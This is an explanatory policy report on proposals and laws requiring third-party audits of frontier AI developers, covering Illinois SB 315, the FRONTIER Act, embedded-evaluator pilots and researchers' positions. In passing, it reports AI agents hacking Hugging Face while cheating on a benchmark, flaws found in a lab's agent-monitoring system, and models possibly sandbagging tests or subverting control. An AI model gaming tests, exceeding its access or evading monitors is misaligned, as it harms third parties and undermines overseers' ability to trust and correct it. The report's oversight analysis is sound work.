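# Mandatory third-party audits of frontier AI developers: the dispute among independent researchers

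## What a third-party audit of an AI developer is

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside body examines the company's claims, systems and practices against a stated standard and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. This report covers audits of frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of them publish a safety framework, which describes how the company identifies and limits severe risks from its models, such as helping someone build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. An Illinois law requires annual outside audits of the largest developers from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require them nationwide.

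Independent researchers disagree about whether third-party audits will find anything, who should choose and pay the auditors, what the auditors must see, and whether the law can rely on the available tests. Some of the disagreement comes from how people use the word "audit". *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use "auditing", "red-teaming", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same policy.

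### Five kinds of outside scrutiny

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves by giving it questions or scenarios and analyzing its responses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An evaluation of this sort doesn't show what the company did with the result.

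Red-teaming is testing in which the tester plays the attacker. Bogen points out that it can have two different aims. A team looking for unforeseen harms needs many kinds of people who are free to test as they choose, while a team checking whether a particular safeguard works needs specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. An exercise at OpenAI in July and August 2026 was of the second kind. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

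A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what its own safety framework or the law requires. If the framework promises a certain test before every release, the auditor looks for the record of the test and checks that the release decision followed from it. Very few audits of this kind have been done in frontier AI so far. When Buck, a Redwood researcher, sorted existing projects by type in a post on the forum LessWrong, the only compliance review he could list was a proposal from GovAI, a research institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the fullest proposal for an auditing system to date, attributes this partly to companies seldom committing to anything precise enough to check. The nearest case it describes is a small one, in which METR read the unredacted version of one safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were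 reasonable.

In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. Compliance alone does not show this, because a company can comply fully with a framework that requires almost nothing of it. METR came close to an adequacy assessment in 2025, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. METR looked at Anthropic's method, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards, but it reviewed one argument about one risk, not the whole framework. Groups such as SaferAI grade whole frameworks, but mostly from public documents.

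An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and METR and Redwood documented what happened. METR proposes to investigate such cases by reading the transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behavior, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

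Buck distinguishes two kinds of assessor. Some generate facts, for instance by testing a model or attacking a safeguard. Others analyze evidence, asking whether facts that mostly come from the company support the company's conclusion. He thinks the skills are different enough that one organization may not need both, and he finds it strange that proposals such as that of Brundage and colleagues do not separate them. He also suspects that outsiders will generate only a small part of the facts that matter to a judgment of risk. If he is right, an auditor will spend much of its time on material the company supplied, and the audit will be only as good as the auditor's means of checking it. A similar concern underlies Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels, a four-step scale on which an audit ranks higher the less it relies on the company's word.

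### Three parties, and why the third needs the first

An audit involves an auditor, an audited company and the people who rely on the report. For a frontier developer, those people include users, business customers, investors, insurers, lawmakers and members of the public who never chose to use the product.

An AI developer knows how it built and tested its models, but it has commercial reasons to present them well. Outsiders without that conflict of interest cannot see the internal evidence. Brundage and colleagues argue that full publication would not fix this, because some details would help attackers get around safeguards, others are legitimate trade secrets, and many need an expert to interpret them. A developer may also use its most dangerous systems only internally, where nobody testing the public product would encounter them. So someone from outside has to examine the private evidence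 and report a conclusion.

Buck calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report leaves out, though he does not mean the term as an insult. This arrangement makes audits useful to outsiders, but it also leaves outsiders dependent on the auditor's judgment.

A November 2026 case shows how far that dependence can go. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied from inside the company how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its top-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted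 evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore know roughly where METR had to choose between interpretations, but they cannot examine the evidence and make those judgments themselves.

Auditors in other industries sort reviews by who carries them out. In a first-party review, the company examines itself, as a developer does for the "system card" it publishes with a new model. A second-party review comes from someone with a stake in the relationship, typically a customer testing a product before buying it. A third-party review comes from an organization with no stake in the result. Some reviews don't fit these categories well. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, but they did so as competitors, who aren't customers and do have a stake in the result.

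A reviewer from a separate organization is not necessarily a third party in the sense used here. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists three functions of outside assessors. They may confirm the developer's own work, test its safety claims by other methods, or supplement its staff with extra expertise and labor. A contractor who supplements the staff is doing the company's first-party review. Bogen avoids the party labels and grades independence as low, medium or high, according to who controls the systems under review, the questions and the disclosure of findings. A high grade requires that nobody restrict what the assessors investigate or how they describe their findings. Very little of the work done with privileged access inside frontier developers would earn that grade.

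### Who assesses frontier models now, and on what terms

The field consists of a few dozen organizations worldwide, according to an estimate Andrew Freedman gave NPR. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for legislation on outside verification. METR is among the best-known organizations in the field. Apollo Research focuses on whether models deceive or scheme against their developers, and Transluce builds tools for understanding what AI agents do. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed, and report that developers have sometimes given government institutes deeper access, such as to the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

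All of this happens because developers agree to it. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice at the end of 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access, which lets them send inputs to a model and read the outputs. White-box access, which lets them inspect the model's weights and internal workings, was rare. Developers negotiated a separate confidential contract with each evaluator, and the work seldom lasted more than a few weeks. SecureBio agreed to five business days for its evaluation of Astra and got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A reporter for Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* saw one contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

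The terms began to change in September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer's premises and systems for a sustained period. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them as having access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models in training, follow decisions and question staff. Anthropic acknowledges in the same announcement that no standards yet exist for what the evaluators should see or how they should report.

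METR has the widest access that either company has announced. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly. Anthropic reserves this arrangement for the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, conducts a narrower review and needs approval to publish.

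OpenAI announced four pilots in November:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the aim as finding out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation, under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
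- METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That places it closer to supplementing the company's staff than to auditing the company.

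The assessors work under tighter conditions than the word "embedded" suggests. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to speak to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that OpenAI had fallen short of its promise of employee-level access. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

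A statutory audit would differ from these arrangements more in who makes the decisions than in technique. At present the developer picks the assessor, agrees to the scope, sets the dates and can decline to repeat the assessment. In September 2026 six technology companies signed an accord at the White House pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but it leaves those choices with the developer. A statute would require the developer to undergo audits whether or not it expected a good result, at intervals and against requirements that it could not waive. The voluntary system was not developed for this purpose, and the Frontier Model Forum explicitly excludes regulatory compliance assessments from its account of what its members do.

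### The main positions

Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this record. Several of their positions are compatible. For example, a law could both require audits and license the auditors.

- Mandate audits now: Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators will stay at the companies' mercy until the law requires outside evaluations and says how extensive they must be.
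- Audits without public standards and consequences give false assurance: Miles Brundage, who favors audits, accepts this much of the objection, since he and his colleagues write that without public oversight auditing could sink into "compliance theater".
- Evaluation science is not ready for legal duties: Alex Mallen of Redwood Research supplies the technical premise, though not the legal conclusion, in telling NPR that test results are very hard to extend beyond the settings of the test.
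- License competing private verifiers: Andrew Freedman's group, Fathom, wants independent verification organizations, private bodies with a government license or recognition, to check developers' work.
- Let public bodies test: Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, takes a mild form of this view, having told NPR that government agencies, academics and civil society can serve as evaluators too.

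## What the laws and bills require

Illinois became the first American state to require frontier developers to undergo outside audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts in 2028, so nobody has yet carried out an audit under it. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Congress has not passed, uses much of the same wording for a compliance audit and adds an adequacy assessment for the very largest companies. Most earlier attempts to require audits failed or lost their audit clauses. The European Union's code of practice and the White House accord bind only companies that choose to sign.

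### Illinois SB 315

The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires audits only for large frontier developers. A company is a frontier developer if it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents to the state.

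The Act is confined to catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
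- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm that builds up across many small incidents falls outside the definition, however large the total.

From January 1, 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above them, the security of model weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

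The auditor determines whether the company has "substantially complied" with the whole section of the Act that contains these duties. Besides the framework, that section requires the company to publish reports on new models, send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. To check the last duty properly, an auditor will have to compare the company's public claims with its internal evidence. The required audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section, even though another clause of the Act accepts a federal law as a substitute only if that law includes audits of incident reporting.

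This is still a compliance audit, so a company with a weak framework could pass it. The auditor must describe and explain any material deviation and recommend better compliance processes, but doesn't have to recommend a better framework. The auditor has the most room for judgment in the required "detailed assessment" of internal controls, which must cover whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out these duties and given them real authority.

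The developer chooses its auditor and may pay it, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells consulting services to the developer could audit it. No state body licenses or approves auditors. An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring specialists. It must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has yet settled equivalents for frontier AI.

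The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The clause mentions only materials, so an auditor who wants to interview staff or run tests on a model would have to argue that "all materials" covers this. Some companies already give embedded evaluators wider access than the clause provides.

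The auditor's report must set out the methods used, the information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The company itself may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency management agency, and if they request access to the report, they still receive a redacted version. The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

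The Act does not penalize a company for a bad audit report alone. The attorney general can sue a company for failing to have an audit, publishing a deficient document, making false statements or breaking its own framework, and a report that describes material deviations could become evidence in such a case. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company subject to the audit duty, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act creates no private right to sue, and it does not stop a company from releasing a model after a damning audit.

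The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties both begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor who starts work in January 2028 will therefore have almost no period of compliance under the Act to examine. The Act requires the audit report to be published within 30 days after the company receives it but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

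### Earlier audit clauses, and other states

The Illinois clause derives from a California bill of 2024, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to "annually retain" an outside auditor from 2026. Parts of the Illinois list of what a report must contain, such as the assessment of internal controls and of the "designation and empowerment" of senior staff, follow SB 1047 almost word for word. California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected to regulating models by their size and cost rather than by the risks of how people deploy them, and he did not single out the audits.

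The summer 2025 drafts of SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's next California bill, postponed the audit requirement to 2030, and legislators removed it before the final votes that September. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required an annual audit and safety protocols specific enough for "the large developer or a third party" to check compliance readily. Legislators cut the audit before passing the bill in June 2025. Both bills faced industry opposition, but the amended texts don't record why legislators removed the audits. The enacted laws require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Unlike the Illinois Act, neither requires annual third-party audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

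Some New York legislators want to restore outside checking. A 2026 bill, with versions in both chambers, would add "third party verification" to the state's frontier AI law. It defines a verifier as anyone, other than an affiliate, whom a large developer engages to verify its compliance with its own framework. Under that definition, a verifier would do roughly the same work as an Illinois auditor.

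In 2025 California legislators also considered regulating the people who check AI systems instead of requiring companies to hire them. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification was optional, but it would have given developers a legal defense against claims for injuries that a certified model caused. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it would not itself require frontier developers to commission audits.

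Utah may be the next state to require audits. State Representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reporting earlier in 2026 and plans to bring it back. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he told a Washington panel in December that Utah lawmakers were weighing an audit mandate and looking for ways to keep auditors independent of the companies that choose and pay them. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied in effect that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard.

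### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It grew out of a broader draft they released in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which already had a section on audits and assessments by independent verification organizations (IVOs). H.R. 9925 keeps the Illinois computing threshold and a very similar definition of catastrophic risk, but it sorts companies by spending as well as revenue.

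| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None required |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and ongoing adequacy assessment |

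Under the spending test, a heavily funded laboratory with few customers could face the federal audit but not the Illinois one, while a company with high revenue and a modest AI budget could face only the Illinois audit. The bill would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

The compliance audit would begin one year after enactment. Its rules on independence, payment and the contents of the report are nearly identical to those in Illinois, but it differs in four ways that matter:

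- The auditor checks compliance with the company's framework only, not with the other publication duties or the ban on misleading statements.
- The framework itself has to meet minimum requirements, which the Under Secretary must issue within 180 days of enactment. This would make an empty framework harder to get away with, though how much harder depends on rules that nobody has written yet.
- The auditor gets timely access to "records, personnel, systems" as well as materials, so the right to interview staff is explicit.
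- Penalties run to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, and the U.S. attorney general can also seek an injunction. A company that went 90 days without hiring an auditor would risk up to $90 million. In Illinois the same failure would cost at most $1 million if a court counted it as a single first violation.

The federal government would probably also see more of the audit report than Illinois officials will. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the attorney general access to a redacted version on request. Another requires a company that redacts any publication under the same section to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The two clauses are somewhat inconsistent, but on a plain reading the second covers audit reports.

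### The adequacy assessment

Very large developers would also have to retain an IVO, which under this bill needs a license from the Under Secretary. The IVO would assess whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines mitigation as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. It sets no fixed ceiling on risk, so a very useful model could lawfully carry more danger than a less useful one. The IVO would have to estimate how much good a model will do to decide whether it is safe enough.

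The bill leaves the choice of tests to each would-be IVO, which submits a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, its procedure for prescribing corrective action, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary may grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, counts this flexibility in testing as one of the bill's main strengths.

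The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if, among other grounds, models that the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation. The IVO can keep its license by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that has doubts therefore has a reason to put them in writing.

The duty to retain an IVO starts one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on the work, so the duty never starts if no applicant qualifies.

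Once it does, the IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company cannot withhold an unfavorable one. The company then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the government a summary of the findings with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. Officials who think a redaction is too broad can ask the Under Secretary to review it.

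The bill makes some allowance for how much frontier AI can change in six months. If the IVO concludes that new information or a change in a model invalidates an earlier favorable finding, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident. All of these duties also cover models that a company uses only internally.

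The bill penalizes a very large developer for failing to retain an IVO, denying it access, missing a filing or misrepresenting facts. It does not expressly require the developer to carry out the IVO's recommendations. However, it instructs the Under Secretary to write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", so the effect of an ordinary adverse finding, such as one of inadequate safeguards, would depend largely on those rules.

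If an IVO found that inadequate mitigation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in most cases, and a final order 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

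A licensed IVO would itself be immune from claims over catastrophic losses from a model it had assessed, unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The injured person would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. The IVO's main incentive to be careful would therefore be the risk of losing its license.

### What the federal bill would do to the Illinois audits, and where it stands

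As introduced, H.R. 9925 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the Illinois, California and New York laws as the kind the clause targets. The clause has no delayed start, but the federal compliance audits would begin only a year after enactment. If Congress had passed this version in mid-2027, for example, it would have blocked the Illinois audits due in January 2028, and the federal audits would not have begun until the middle of that year.

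Illinois lets a developer comply with its Act by complying with a federal law or guidance document that the state emergency management agency has designated. The agency can designate one only if its standards, including its audit requirements, are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A breach of the designated federal rules then counts as a breach of the Illinois Act.

The FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page listed no later action as of early September. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

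On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would turn the original text's ban on state laws into a federal floor, so that more protective state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also extend disclosure and audit duties to recursive self-improvement, where AI does most of the work of building its successors. Politico also reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

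Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so any version that the outgoing members do not pass will have to be reintroduced in January 2027, when Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, take control. It may then compete with a bill from Ted Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus. He is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill", also with a federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, as Keith reports, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center did not expect to see one signed in that time. For now, developers have to plan for the Illinois timetable.

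### Europe's code and the White House accord

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Companies can show they meet those duties by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own testing.

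The code allows two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if it shows that the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. It can also skip it if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Given how few evaluators there are, the second exception could matter a good deal. Even where neither exception applies, the outside evaluator has to evaluate the model but does not have to check whether the company kept its promises.

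The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is also voluntary, and it is weaker still because no agency or court can enforce its pledges.

### The requirements side by side

| | What is audited | Against what standard | By whom | Who pays | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Compliance with the framework and related publication duties | The company's own framework and the Act | An unlicensed third party that the company chooses | The company; the fee cannot depend on the result | Redacted publication; possible suit for up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
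| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Compliance with the framework | The company's own framework, subject to federal minimums | An unlicensed third party that the company chooses | The company; the fee cannot depend on the result | Redacted publication; possible suit for up to $1 million per violation per day, or an injunction |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (bill) | Framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | A federally licensed IVO that the company retains | Not spelled out; funding and conflict rules to follow | A written response and a second opinion; referral for an emergency order if the danger is imminent |
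| EU code of practice (voluntary) | A model's systemic risks | The company's own criteria for acceptable risk | Independent external evaluators, with two exceptions | Left to the company | The company weighs the result in deciding whether the risk is acceptable |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Left largely to the company | No binding standard | An auditor or evaluator that the company chooses | Left to the company | No legal consequence |

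## The case for requiring audits now

The argument for making audits a legal duty has six steps:

1. A developer's claims about safety rest on facts that outsiders cannot see.
2. Publishing documents about those facts does not let outsiders verify them.
3. Companies have too much at stake to check their own claims reliably.
4. Other industries with dangerous or complex products use outside auditors.
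5. While audits remain voluntary, a developer can refuse them, narrow them or stop them.
6. The law should therefore require them.

A researcher can support audits but oppose making them mandatory, or have no view on whether they should be. Much of the support that people cite for mandates is only support for audits.

### Why outsiders cannot check the claims

Brundage and colleagues expect private information to become more important as models improve. Some customers already get versions of a model with fewer guardrails, which the public cannot test. Future models may also deliberately underperform in tests, which would make their answers a poor guide to their abilities. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, add that even board members and employees on unrelated projects often cannot tell whether their own company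 follows its safety framework.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies largely on publication. A company chooses the standards in its framework but must then follow them, including for models that only its own staff use (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The law grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The report warned that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing the tobacco industry, where companies distorted public understanding even though the evidence was available. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes this warning in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), and expects that without outside verification California will be able to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

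This shows that somebody has to verify the claims, but not that the verifier should be a private auditor. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own precautions and government bodies do the verifying. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight because they doubt that most governments can keep enough specialists or adapt fast enough, and because they don't want a single institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. Someone with more faith in public agencies could accept the argument so far and ask for government inspectors instead.

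### Self-assessment and the example of other industries

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that supported the Illinois law, says in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that AI companies "grade their own homework". Brundage and colleagues argue that when a company assesses itself, employees who share the same assumptions may miss the same risks. They add that a company that wants to release a model on schedule may press its safety team to narrow its work or sign off early. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, point out that whoever tests a general-purpose model has great discretion over the method. A company testing its own model could therefore tilt the result without falsifying anything.

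Some of the historical evidence for this step is weaker than it looks. Soder and Oueslati cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as reasons not to rely on internal testing, but Enron and Wirecard had outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues use the same two scandals to warn against auditors who depend on a few large clients. Boeing is the better example because it had too much freedom to certify its own work before the 737 MAX disasters.

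Soder and Oueslati also ask why AI models should be exempt from outside assessment when European law requires it for syringes and boilers. Their closest precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires outside audits of the largest online platforms every year, even though the technology is sensitive and few assessors had experience with it. Brundage and colleagues observe that many such requirements came only after a disaster. The United States, for instance, began requiring approval of new drugs after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues hope frontier AI can come under similar requirements without a catastrophe.

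I expect critics to make two replies, both with some force. First, other industries haven't always needed a legal duty. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products because customers avoid products without its mark. Second, boiler inspectors have a settled standard for a safe boiler, while Brundage and colleagues concede that existing AI regulations contain few substantive standards. The comparison therefore supports compliance audits, which can use the company's own framework as their standard, more strongly than adequacy assessments.

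### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

*Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Each contributed to at least one section, but only Brundage necessarily endorses every claim. Several work for organizations that could be hired as auditors, so they have relevant expertise but also a stake in whether audits are required.

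They want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or the development of weapons;
- unintended behavior, such as an AI agent permanently deleting important files or escaping human control;
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of customers' data;
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

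To test this list, they looked at the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found that the categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. They deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing analytical skills because they rely on AI. The list is still much broader than the Illinois Act, under which one user's dependence on a chatbot would not count as a catastrophic risk, so an Illinois auditor could do excellent work without looking at the fourth category.

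For each category, the auditor would verify the company's claims and also compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The auditor would do this for the company as a whole. An auditor who studies one model can be right about the model and wrong about the company, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an "abstraction error". They describe four ways it can happen:

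- The auditor examines the flagship product while the company runs a riskier model internally.
- The company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit, and the findings no longer apply.
- A model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but does harm as part of an agent that uses many tools over a long task.
- The company protects its public service well and the servers that store its models badly.

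An auditor needs to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. If a company cannot account for some of its computing power, it may have trained a model that the auditor doesn't know about. Interviews may reveal that staff routinely skip steps that the written policy requires.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Not every audit can go this deep, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits on their scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their cost figures are rough estimates, and the last column gives their view in January 2026.

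| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor examines | What the auditor can find | What the auditor assumes or cannot rule out | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, from the outside; some private documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Takes company statements largely at face value; cannot rule out hidden systems or concealment | Already |
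| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Key systems in more depth; samples of logs and decision records; staff in several departments | Sloppy practice; selective use of favorable test results; basic security failures | Assumes the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, including their internal workings; any process or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Assumes the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
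| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware; facilities, through unannounced inspections by separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Cannot rule out entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, though they acknowledge that some other industries wouldn't call work at this level an audit. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. Even METR's current access at Anthropic falls short of AAL-3, because it excludes model architecture. AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties, and they think it might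 one day be needed to check an agreement between the United States and China.

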